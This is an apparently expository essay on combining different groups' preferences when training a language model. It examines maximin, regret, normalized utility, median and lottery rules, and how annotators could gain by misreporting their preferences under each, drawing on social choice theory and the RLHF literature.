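Hostile groups can gain influence under other rules too. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes that an extremely advanced AI should do what most existing people would want in common if they knew what it knew, could think as fast and understood themselves perfectly. Because people might still disagree, one version adds a parliament in which each person's delegate negotiates over what the AI should do.

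The delegates negotiate as if one vote, drawn at random, would decide the outcome, although no lottery takes place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a parliament of this kind for one person torn between several moral theories. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) explains why the lottery seems attractive when the delegates represent different people. The majority has to offer the minority something, whereas without the lottery a united 51% could do whatever it liked to the other 49%, even if it barely cared.

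But the lottery also rewards people who want to hurt others. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely want the AI to punish all heretics as severely as possible. Suppose that there is one fanatic among 100 people, that the other 99 agree on an outcome worth 1 to each of them, and that the maximum punishment is worth $-M$. Without a deal, each of the 99 expects

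$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times M$$

The other delegates will accept any certain outcome better than the lottery. If $M$ is 10, they need at least 0.89. If it is 100, they will accept an outcome worth nothing to them, and if it is 1,000, they will accept a punishment worth −9. The fanatic's delegate agrees too, preferring a certain lesser punishment to a 1% chance of the full one. The others therefore concede more when the fanatic wants a worse harm. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting that this is reason enough to abandon the lottery as a starting point.

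The fanatic's case involves bargaining rather than maximin. In bargaining, the fanatic gains influence from what others stand to lose, so more severe harm gives it more power. Under maximin, H gains influence from its own dissatisfaction, and more severe harm to T reduces that influence. If demeaning answers were worth −7.1 to T instead of 0.1, maximin would cut their share from half to about 8%, because T would otherwise become the worst-off group. The calculation for the fanatic therefore cannot show how much power H would have over a model trained with maximin.

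Both rules treat a wish to hurt somebody as a claim like any other, and small numbers don't stop a hostile group under either. Under one rule, H gets half the answers whatever its size. Under the other, a fanatic who is one in a million can make up for being rare by wanting something correspondingly worse.

### Allowing only changes that harm nobody

One proposed repair would let the delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This would rule out punishing heretics. Cederborg argues that it would also rule out every other option, leaving the delegates nothing to vote on, because a powerful AI would make at least one person among billions worse off whatever it did, even if it did nothing.

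Two people can be enough to produce this result. One would rather have no AI than an AI that leaves heretics unpunished, because he thinks such an AI would be wicked. The other is a heretic who would rather have no AI than suffer punishment. Any AI must either punish the heretic or not, so one of the two will prefer having no AI.

The argument is valid, but it depends on comparing each option with a world that has no AI. If we instead compare the options with a world in which the AI exists and does nothing, then doing nothing is always available and makes nobody worse off. Similarly, if the baseline is the current language model, a developer can always keep that model without making anyone worse off. Cederborg's conclusion then weakens from "no option is permitted" to "no change is permitted".

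Cederborg's claim also requires someone whose objection no benefit can outweigh. Suppose H wants accuracy as well as T's humiliation, and a more accurate model would be worth an extra 0.1 to each group. If H loses 0.75 for every unit T gains, H loses 0.075 from T's improvement and still has a net gain of 0.025. The change is then a Pareto improvement despite H's hostility. H would be worse off only if it lost more than one unit for each unit T gained. Billions of people may well include someone that implacable, so the claim is plausible for individual vetoes. A handful of groups is less likely to include an equally implacable group, because a group's utility averages over its members and a single fanatic cannot block a change that the rest welcome.

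When the model can only choose between neutral and demeaning answers, however, every change hurts H or T. If the current model is neutral, the rule protects T completely. But if half its answers are already demeaning, H can veto any improvement. The rule therefore preserves whatever the model already does, so a developer would first have to make sure that the starting point was acceptable. The developer could instead ignore objections based on hostility to others, but then T's protection would depend on the filter, and the filter's problems would return.

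### Filtering preferences or restricting responses

Under Cederborg's own filter, a preference about a person counts only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person approves of counting it. This fits H and T better than Dworkin's test does. It excludes H's wish for demeaning answers because that wish is about T's members, who would not approve of counting it, but it keeps T's wish about how the model portrays T. The filter's weak point is the exception for concern, since an inquisitor who sincerely believes that punishment saves souls could claim to qualify.

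A later example from Cederborg involves no malice. Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everybody else wants him to stop being the kind of person who likes it. An AI that did what the group wanted would change him, but an AI that gave him a real say over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do what a group wants and also give each member this protection. That follows only if doing what a group wants means counting every wish its members have. Harsanyi and Dworkin would remove some preferences and then combine everyone's remaining ones.

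The alternative is to leave the preferences as they are and restrict which responses the model may give. Dworkin defends individual rights partly on the ground that no one can tell from votes which part of a preference is personal and which is external, so a democracy can protect people more reliably by ruling out certain decisions. Reward data have the same limitation, which gives a developer good reason to prefer restrictions. A reviewer can judge whether an answer demeans T without knowing why anyone likes it. Restrictions can also protect people who supplied no data, without anyone calculating how much worse off each group's inclusion makes the others.

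But H keeps its leverage even when responses are restricted. If the model may give only neutral answers about T, H stays at 0.2 on those questions, and maximin favours H elsewhere to compensate. Suppose these questions make up half the total, and the groups disagree about style on the other half. H values its favourite style at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.4, and T's values are the reverse. Even if H always gets its favourite, its average over all questions is only 0.5, against 0.65 for T, so maximin selects H's style every time. If H were as happy with neutral answers as T is, each group would get its style half the time. H therefore gains control over questions unrelated to T because its wish to demean T is frustrated.

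A developer can prevent this by both restricting the responses and leaving the restricted questions out of both groups' utilities, which restores the even split on style. The developer doesn't have to estimate how H would feel without its hostility, but this method also discards both groups' harmless preferences about those questions, such as how long the answers should be.

Someone still has to decide which answers to restrict, and an answer's wording may not be enough to settle this. A historian may need examples of propaganda against T, and T's own members may want to joke about themselves in terms they would not accept from H. Chang argues that people should be able to waive rights of this kind, which would allow the jokes if T's members agreed among themselves. The historian's request needs an exception based on purpose, which again requires the developer to judge motives.

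## The incentive to appear dissatisfied

If being hard to please brings influence, people could try to acquire an expensive taste or pretend to have one. Acquiring one is nearly always a bad choice, because the person then has to live with the dissatisfaction it causes, while someone who pretends gets the influence without it.

### Acquiring an expensive taste

Dworkin raised the worry that people would cultivate expensive tastes if society compensated them for the cost. Kaplow doubts that the worry is warranted. He calls choosing such a taste "prima facie irrational", since compensation at best makes up for the satisfaction a person loses by acquiring it.

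Suppose that Steve starts out liking hamburgers as much as Harry does. Each has £10 and gets 50 units of welfare. Steve then develops his taste for steak, and the state equalises welfare, leaving both with 16.7 units. Steve now has most of the money, but he has lost two thirds of his welfare. The loss is smaller in a larger society. With 999 people like Harry, everyone ends up at 49.8 units, and Steve needs almost £50 to reach that level. He is still slightly worse off than when he had £10 and liked hamburgers.

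Full equality of welfare is the most generous of the usual systems for Steve, and Kaplow points out that people would be indifferent between cheap and expensive tastes only under such a system. If compensation is partial, they do better with cheap ones. A state that maximised total welfare would give Steve nothing, because each pound does more for Harry, so Steve's new taste would hurt him twice.

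People do acquire expensive tastes, and Dworkin mentions that they may do so carelessly, on a whim, by mistake or even perversely. Kaplow adds that compensation could make such accidents more common, just as people with insurance take less care. In the society of 1,000, Steve loses only 0.2 units through his carelessness, but society as a whole loses about 200.

The same reasoning applies to a shared model. In the earlier example, the harder-to-please version of group E got response b every time instead of 73% of the time, but its utility was 0.40 instead of 0.61. In general, ties aside, if the worst-off group under maximin comes to enjoy some responses less and none more, the highest minimum utility that any policy can reach will stay the same or fall, and the group cannot end up better off.

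### Pretending to have one

Suppose that E really values b at 0.8 but gives feedback as if it valued b at 0.4. Training produces a model that always gives b. E's true utility rises from 0.61 to 0.80, and A's falls from 0.61 to 0.50. Any reported value for b between 0.1 (E's value for a) and 0.5 (A's value for b) has the same effect, because E then never appears better off than A.

Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain this in terms of the outcomes a person can bring about by varying their own report once everyone else has reported. A method is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always brings about the person's favourite of those outcomes. Under maximin, E can get b every time, but it gets b only 73% of the time if it reports honestly.

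A can pretend too. Suppose that each group reports that the other's favourite response is worth nothing and its own is worth 0.4. Maximin then gives each response half the time. If A halves its reported value to 0.2, the model gives A's favourite two thirds of the time. If E does the same, the split returns to half each, and A can halve its report again. Both groups have a reason to keep lowering their reports until they appear to get almost nothing from any response, and the reports then contain hardly any information about how satisfied they are. With a KL penalty, reported values this small would leave the model close to the reference model.

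### A proof for MaxMin-RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. Their example, which is separate from the example of A and E, has two labelers (the people who compare responses) and two responses, again called a and b.

Each response has two measurable features, say detail and warmth. Response a has the features (1/2, 1/2), and b has (3/4, 0). A labeler's utility is a weighted sum of the features. Labeler 1 has the weights (1, 0) and so cares only about detail, while labeler 2 has the weights (1/2, 1/2) and cares equally about both. To get b, labeler 1 reports the weights (1, −1), claiming to dislike warmth.

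| Response | True value to labeler 1 | Value that labeler 1 reports | Value to labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

If both labelers are honest, the lower value is 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, so maximin selects a. After the lie, a appears worthless to labeler 1, so the lower reported value is 0 for a and 3/8 for b, and maximin selects b. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

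The proof considers policies that always give the same response, but the lie also works when the model can randomise. If the model gives b with probability $q$, the reported utilities are

$$\tilde{u}_1 = \tfrac{3}{4}q \qquad\qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{8}q$$

These are equal at $q = 4/7$, which is therefore the maximin policy. Labeler 1's true utility is 1/2 + 1/4 × 4/7 = 9/14, or about 0.64, which is less than 3/4 but still more than the 1/2 that honesty would bring. (With honest reports, labeler 2 is never better off than labeler 1, so even a policy that can randomise always gives a.)

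A less extreme lie works better. Suppose labeler 1 reports the weights (1/2, 0), half the true weights. The reported values are then 1/4 for a and 3/8 for b. Labeler 1 now appears worse off than labeler 2 unless the model always gives b, in which case they are level.

| Weights that labeler 1 reports | How often the model gives b | True utility of labeler 1 | Utility of labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
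| (1, 0), the truth | Never | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1) | 57% | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| (1/2, 0) | Always | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Labelers report comparisons rather than weights, but they can answer as if their weights were different. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeler 1 would choose b over a 56% of the time. Someone with weights (1, −1) would choose b 68% of the time, and someone with weights (1/2, 0) would choose it 53% of the time. Labeler 1 could imitate the halved weights by answering half of the questions with a coin toss.

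This trick depends on where the scale's zero point is. In this example, a response with no detail and no warmth is worth zero, and both responses are worth more than that, so a labeler who reports weaker preferences looks less satisfied. If both responses were below zero, labeler 1 would have to exaggerate to appear worse off. Rescaling everyone's utilities to a common range would make halving pointless, but labelers could still lie in other ways.

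The lie raises the average utility from 0.5 to about 0.56 when the model always gives b, but it lowers the true minimum, which the developer meant to protect.

The proof also assumes unlimited data, omits the KL penalty and treats each labeler as a group, whereas in practice a group is a cluster of people. A single liar in a cluster of 100 supplies about 1% of its comparisons and has little effect, but in a cluster of five the same person supplies 20%. A few dozen coordinated accounts giving similar, distinctive answers might also form their own cluster, which could have as much leverage as one with thousands of members unless the developer limits influence by population share.

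### Lying to an averaging method

Averaging can be manipulated too, sometimes with worse damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues also examined a method that estimates each labeler's rewards separately and maximises their average. Suppose that ten labelers value response a at 1 each and b at nothing, while an eleventh values b at 0.01 and a at nothing. Response b also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to care about that feature enormously, b can have the higher estimated average. Choosing b then gains the eleventh labeler 0.01 and loses each of the others 1.

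This lie works by exaggerating the strength of a preference, which also benefits labelers in ordinary pooled training. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler whose choices are partly random gains by making them more consistent. Someone who would honestly choose a response 70% of the time moves the pooled frequency further by choosing it every time. Their choices are then 50 percentage points from an even split instead of 20, which makes them two and a half times as influential.

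In that analysis, however, a labeler who supplies 1% of the comparisons on a question contributes only 1% of the pooled frequency, so a lie can at most turn a weak preference into a full vote. Under maximin, a lie can take a group from no influence to complete control, as it did for labeler 1.

### Midpoints and medians

The difference between maximin and other rules is easiest to see when people disagree about one quantity. Suppose three groups want answers of 300, 400 and 700 words, and each group's dissatisfaction is the distance between the length it wants and the length it gets. To minimize the largest distance, a developer should choose 500 words, the midpoint of the two extremes, which leaves the first and third groups each 200 words from what they want.

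But the first group can claim to want 100 words. The midpoint then falls to 400, which is only 100 words from what the first group really wants but 300 words from what the third group wants. The third group can respond by claiming to want 900 words, which brings the midpoint back to 500. The middle group has no influence unless it also pretends to be extreme.

If the median, 400 words, is used, no group gains by exaggerating. If the first group claims to want 100 words instead of 300, the median doesn't change, and if it claims to want more than 400, the median moves further from the 300 it really wants. The drawback is that the third group is 300 words from the length it wants, while the midpoint would have left no group more than 200 words away.

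Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, calculated how much a developer must give up for honesty in problems of this kind. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee that the largest distance will be less than twice the smallest possible value. Randomness reduces this factor to 3/2. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) describes the rule that achieves this, which selects the lowest and highest wishes with probability 1/4 each and the midpoint with probability 1/2.

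This rule makes exaggeration pointless because a group that exaggerates sometimes gets what it asked for. If the first group wants 300 words but claims to want 100, the midpoint moves 100 words closer to its real wish. This helps half the time, for an expected gain of 1/2 × 100 = 50 words. But a quarter of the time the group gets answers of 100 words, which are 200 words too short, so the expected loss is 1/4 × 200 = 50 words and cancels the gain.

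The result is encouraging for maximin because it limits how much worse the worst-off group can do. But it assumes that each person has a single ideal point on a line and that their dissatisfaction is measured by distance from that point, whereas people judge a language model's answers by many criteria at once.

### The limit on strategyproof methods

Without such restrictions, ensuring honest reports can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, where $k$ is the number of labelers. More data does not help, since the bound holds even when the developer knows everyone's reported preferences exactly.

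The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. It concerns voting rules that do not use chance and can select at least three alternatives. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn elections into training problems. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeler who values their first choice at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A training method that selects one of the responses then works as a voting rule. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule, and by the theorem it must either have a dictator or be limited to two fixed alternatives.

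Both possibilities can have terrible results. Suppose the dictator's favourite response is worth almost nothing to the other labelers, who all share a favourite that is the dictator's close second choice. Following the dictator produces a total welfare of about 1, while the other response would have produced almost $k$. A rule that can only choose between two responses does badly whenever nobody likes either of them.

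Randomising does not avoid the bound. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof voting rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two alternatives. Suppose 100 labelers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all value one compromise at 0.99. Always giving the compromise produces an average value of 0.99. Picking a dictator by lottery gives each labeler their favourite one time in 100, so the average is about 0.01. The rules limited to two alternatives could select the compromise, but with enough possible responses there will always be some compromise that they hardly ever select.

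The theorem is about average welfare, whereas a maximin developer tries to maximise the minimum. But the last example limits the minimum as well. The compromise gives everyone 0.99, while the lottery gives an average of about 0.01, so somebody gets no more than that. In the worst case, then, a strategyproof version of maximin would also fall far short of what honest reports would make possible.

### Taking medians

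Some researchers would use payments to make people honest, for example by charging them for the losses they cause others. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. They instead avoid the bound by assuming that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can set the average level of each feature independently of the rest. Greater warmth, for instance, would then never require less detail.

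The Pessimistic Median of MLEs method computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each labeler's weights, meaning the weights that make that person's recorded choices most probable, along with a margin of error. For each feature, it then finds the median of the labelers' weights. The margins of error allow many possible medians, and the method selects the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

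If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. The best policy has as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. Someone who likes warmth already gets what they want if the median weight on warmth is positive. If it is negative, claiming to like warmth even more doesn't change the median.

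In practice the weights are estimates, and errors can change the sign of a median, which may leave some room for lying. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, the most that a person can gain by lying is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\kappa \sqrt{d/n}$$

The number $\kappa$ is higher when the person's comparisons give little information about some of the policies that the model might adopt. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. The average welfare that the method gives up is roughly

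$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first part shrinks as the number of labelers $k$ grows, but the second part grows, so a developer who doubles the number of labelers needs four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second part constant.

The first part also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more labelers join. This is reasonable if the weights are spread evenly around the average, but it can fail when a small group has strong preferences. Suppose 95 labelers put a weight of −0.1 on some feature and five put a weight of 10 on it. The average weight is about 0.4 and the median is −0.1, and recruiting more people in the same proportions changes neither. The method would keep the feature as low as possible, even though raising it would increase average welfare. A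 developer who adopts maximin to protect small groups would lose that protection by switching to medians.

### Votes and lotteries

Wojtowicz and colleagues ignore the strength of preferences. For each question the model will face, they use a person's estimated preferences only to determine which of two responses that person would choose, and count that choice as a vote. The developer can then use any rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to win and a response with every vote always wins. If a person's welfare is a sum over all the questions, they can do no better than vote honestly on each one, and they cannot exaggerate how strongly they feel.

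Majority rule is one such rule, and it would ignore E whenever E disagrees with A. A developer could instead toss a coin between the two responses whenever anyone disagrees. This rule also meets both conditions, so nobody gains by lying, but a single dissenter would get their preferred response in about half of the disputed cases. Making a method strategyproof therefore does not necessarily reduce the influence of small groups. The coin toss also gives trivial and serious objections the same weight.

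The random dictatorship that would leave E deciding one answer in twenty belongs to the same family, since it gives each response with probability proportional to its votes. A person's report matters only when the lottery selects that person, and they then do best by reporting honestly. The developer has to fix everyone's chances in advance so that nobody can improve them by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to run a separate model for each person.

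But there is no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do compared with the best possible average. Suppose 99 people each prefer response x to response y by 1 unit, and one person prefers y by 200 units. Always giving y would produce 101 more units in total than always giving x. A random dictatorship would give x 99% of the time, so on average it would do worse than choosing between them by coin toss.

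Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such pattern in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, driverless-car dilemmas and language model responses. The random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and less where the average majority was larger. On the language model data, though, it left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random.

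### Do real annotators misreport?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of methods for learning collective decisions from data, describes annotators as "strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". This claim about incentives rests on theory, and there is little evidence that real annotators or groups of users misreport their preferences to steer a model.

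Most annotators probably have little reason to lie about their preferences. A person would tell the lies in these examples only if they knew how the developer combines preferences, had some idea of what others want and cared about the resulting model. Someone paid to compare answers for an afternoon may meet none of these conditions, but an advocacy group whose members use the model every day could meet all of them, especially if the developer announced that it was using maximin to protect dissatisfied groups. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if developers adopted maximin openly.

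Unreliable answers are much better documented. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having a real opinion, make up a preference on the spot or understand the same question differently. In two datasets, they found that the inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions, so they would not average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

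Maximin can reward carelessness in the same way it rewards lying, though none of this shows that anyone lied. If labeler 1 answered half the questions at random out of boredom, the estimated weights would be about half the true ones, and the model would always give b, as it would after a deliberate lie.

Repeating a question can expose careless answers, but not consistent lies. If E pretends to value b at 0.4, its comparisons look exactly like those of a group that really does. To tell them apart, the developer would need other evidence of how satisfied the group is.

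## Judging each group against its own best outcome

Maximin depends on how satisfied each group is, but comparisons between responses show only which response a group prefers and how strongly. One proposed remedy is to compare what each group gets with the best outcome it could have had. Priority then goes to the group that falls furthest short, which need not be the one with the lowest utility. This removes influence that comes from noisy data or an arbitrary zero point, but groups with extreme or inflexible wishes keep much of their influence.

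### Four answers from the same comparisons

Suppose a developer has only comparisons from groups A and E. The comparisons show that A prefers response a by 0.4 and that E prefers response b by 0.3. The values in the original example fit these gaps, and maximin always gives b under those values. But the developer could set each group's zero point elsewhere, and the resulting values would fit just as well.

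| Zero point for each group | A's values for a and b | E's values for a and b | How often maximin gives b |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 100% |
| The response it likes less | 0.4 and 0 | 0 and 0.3 | 57% |
| Midway between the two | 0.2 and −0.2 | −0.15 and 0.15 | 50% |
| The response it likes more | 0 and −0.4 | −0.3 and 0 | 43% |

E's complete control in the first row depends on the assumption that E starts out worse off, which no comparison could confirm. MaxMin-RLHF does not adjust its reward models to a common zero point, so it could produce any row of the table.

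The size of the gaps is uncertain too. A more general version of the Bradley-Terry formula includes a number $\eta$ for how reliably people choose the response they prefer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\eta\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)}$$

Comparisons reveal only the product of $\eta$ and the gap. If $\eta$ is half as large for E as for A, perhaps because E's members answer in a hurry, E's preferences will look half as strong as they are.

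Differences within a group add a further problem. If a group chooses some response 70% of the time, every member may prefer it by 0.85, or half may prefer it by 2.2 while the other half are indifferent, which makes the average gap 1.1. Halpern and colleagues show that a group's total choices cannot generally determine its average welfare. They mention that the time people take to answer may carry some information about how strongly they feel.

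### Disagreement that looks like neglect

Objectives based on loss do have a natural zero point, but it can mislead. The robust method that Ramesh and colleagues tested gives more weight to groups whose recorded choices the model fits badly, and a loss of 0 would mean a perfect fit. If the members of a group choose one response 60% of the time and the other 40%, no model can achieve that. The best it can do is to give the first response a probability of 60%, and the average loss is then

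$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

For a group that splits 90 to 10, the lowest possible loss is 0.325. Treating every choice as a coin toss would give either group a loss of 0.693.

The divided group therefore looks neglected even when the model fits it as well as possible. The other group's loss would reach 0.673 only if the model gave about 51% probability to the response that group chooses 90% of the time.

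Now suppose that both groups favour the same response and the model has to make one prediction for both. Minimising the largest loss produces a prediction of 60%, which is exactly right for the divided group. The other group's loss is then 0.551, which is 0.226 more than necessary, but this excess doesn't affect the prediction because 0.551 is still below the divided group's loss of 0.673.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) derives the general condition under which worst-group training for linear regression selects the model that best fits the noisiest group. This happens when that group's unavoidable error is at least as large as the model's error on every other group, even if it fits those groups badly.

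A group may split 60 to 40 because people answer carelessly, because they find the question ambiguous, or because the group consists of two smaller groups that disagree. In the last case the developer should separate them, because giving the combined group more weight does not settle which smaller group's preferences the model should follow.

### Regret and normalized utility

The regret of group $g$ is the gap between the most that any available policy could give it and what it gets:

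$$\mathrm{Regret}_g(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u_g(\pi') - u_g(\pi)$$

A minimax regret objective chooses the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The idea comes from statistical decision theory. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) adapts it to training models that must do well on several kinds of data. The paper uses loss instead of utility, so regret is a model's loss minus the lowest attainable loss.

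Adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes its best score and its actual score equally, so regret does not depend on the zero point. Regret also leaves out the unavoidable part of a loss. In the prediction example, minimax regret gives the shared response a probability of 76%, where each group's loss is 0.064 above its own minimum. The earlier group with noisy data also has its unavoidable loss removed. It already gets its preferred response, so its regret is zero and training no longer favours it.

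But regret still depends on the scale of each group's utilities. Normalization removes that as well:

$$\tilde{u}_g(\pi) = \frac{u_g(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} u_g(\pi')}{\max_{\pi'} u_g(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} u_g(\pi')}$$

Normalized maximin rescales each group's utilities so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1, then maximises the lowest score. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual reasons for rescaling. It stops a maximin rule from favouring whoever's utilities are on the smallest scale, and makes the rule compare people by the fraction of their possible happiness that they achieve.

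Some versions simply divide by each group's maximum, so the result again depends on where zero is set. In the example of A and E, equalising these fractions gives b 63% of the time. Adding 1 to every utility first changes this to 50%.

Normalized maximin is closely related to a bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Their solution measures gains from what each party would get if negotiations failed. It gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If failure means the worst policy for each group, this is the same as normalized maximin for two groups. With three or more groups, requiring equal fractions can rule out gains for some groups that maximin would allow. A developer could instead define failure as keeping the current model, but that would favour the groups whose wishes the model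 already meets.

For A and E, let $q$ be the probability of response b. A's regret is $0.4q$ and E's is $0.3(1-q)$, which are equal at $q = 3/7$. The normalized utilities are $1-q$ and $q$, which are equal at $q = 1/2$.

| Rule | How often the model gives b | Utility of A | Utility of E | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 100% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.495 |
| Normalized maximin | 50% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.678 |
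| Minimax regret | 43% | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.704 |
| Average | 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.860 |

Both remedies recover at least half of the loss in population average that maximin causes. But E, with only 5% of the population, still gets its preferred response nearly half the time because neither formula includes group size. E's effective weight under both rules is 57%, the lowest weight that would produce the maximin result. When the compromise response c is available, minimax regret selects it 86% of the time and normalized maximin selects it 80% of the time, and both select response a otherwise.

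The two rules differ more when E's preference is weaker or stronger.

| E's value for b | E's gain from b over a | Maximin | Minimax regret | Normalized maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 73% | 64% | 50% |

The last three columns show how often the model gives b. Maximin gives E less control as its gain rises, while minimax regret gives it more. Suppose two groups want different responses, and switching to the first group's favourite means that group gains $G$ and the other loses $L$. Under minimax regret, the first group gets its favourite with probability $G/(G+L)$. Normalized maximin treats near-indifference exactly like a strong preference, so even a tiny gap that appeared by chance would count in full. Regret therefore seems the better rule when a developer has some reason to trust the relative sizes of the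 gaps. If the gaps mostly reflect how carefully people answered, normalization is safer, at least for groups that clearly have a preference.

### What the proofs and experiments support

Agarwal and Zhang prove with a small example that minimising the largest loss can leave a large regret. One data source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model has to make the same prediction for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

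| Prediction | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the coin toss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a better shared estimate than 0.6. Minimising the largest loss still selects 0.6, because 0.25 of the coin toss's loss is noise that no prediction can remove. Regret subtracts this noise, so minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

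They also give a case in which worst-case loss chooses better. Here there are three models and two groups. (Their third model has a loss slightly above 0.5 for the first group, and the table uses 0.51.)

| Model | Loss of first group | Loss of second group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

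Minimax regret selects model 2, although model 3 would reduce the second group's loss by 0.5 and increase the first group's by only 0.01. Agarwal and Zhang call model 3 "arguably the right choice". Minimax regret doesn't select it because model 1 suits the first group perfectly, which makes that group's regret large under both of the other models. Neither rule selects model 1, yet if we removed it from the list, minimax regret would select model 3.

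A language model can randomise, which weakens this result. Mixing models 1 and 3 in roughly equal proportions lowers the largest regret to 0.28, and model 2 is no longer used. But the first group still gains from having an option that is excellent for it and terrible for the other group. A developer who generates more candidate responses for one group than for another could unintentionally shift the balance between them in this way.

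Later work confirms the theoretical advantage, but the practical evidence is mixed. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the available models can fit each environment (source of data), unequal noise does not affect the minimax regret solution, whereas minimising the largest squared error can favour the noisiest environment. The paper's simulations gave every environment the same level of noise, so they do not test this advantage.

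The researchers also predicted house prices in the 25 largest counties of California, training on 20 counties at a time and testing on the other five. The version trained to minimise the largest error had a lower worst-county error than the one trained for low regret in four of the five tests. In the first test, the worst-county errors were 1.18 and 1.45. The comparison favours the error-trained version because both were scored by largest error, but it shows that training for low regret can leave some group with a noticeably larger error.

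Regret also takes more computation, because the developer has to know each group's best outcome. In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) point out that Agarwal and Zhang's method first fits a separate model for every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. For squared error, they prove that a different objective has the same solution, and in their experiments it took less time and performed about as well. A developer using reward models for language would face another problem, because a model fitted to few comparisons tends to overrate some response. This makes the group's best outcome look better than it is, which inflates the group's regret and gives a small group influence it should not have.

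The closest work on language models is *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which compares each group's average utility with the best it could get from any fixed lottery over responses that stays close enough to a reference model. Distortion is the best utility divided by the actual one, so a distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of its best outcome.

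Their method learns from one comparison per user, and groups can overlap. It keeps a separate lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. With unlimited data and utilities between 0 and 1, no group's distortion exceeds

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\eta} + 1}{e^{\eta} - 1}$$

The guaranteed factor is 1.08 when $\eta = 1$ and 2.07 when $\eta = 4$. The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the response they prefer reveals nothing about how much they prefer it. Occasional inconsistency shows that the responses are close in value to them. No method can guarantee a better factor in the worst case, but a group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite response and the reference model permits it.

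Brodkey and colleagues ran a test on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, looking at the whole sample and at groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that gave everybody the same lottery. The worst-served group therefore got about 93% of its best outcome instead of 78%.

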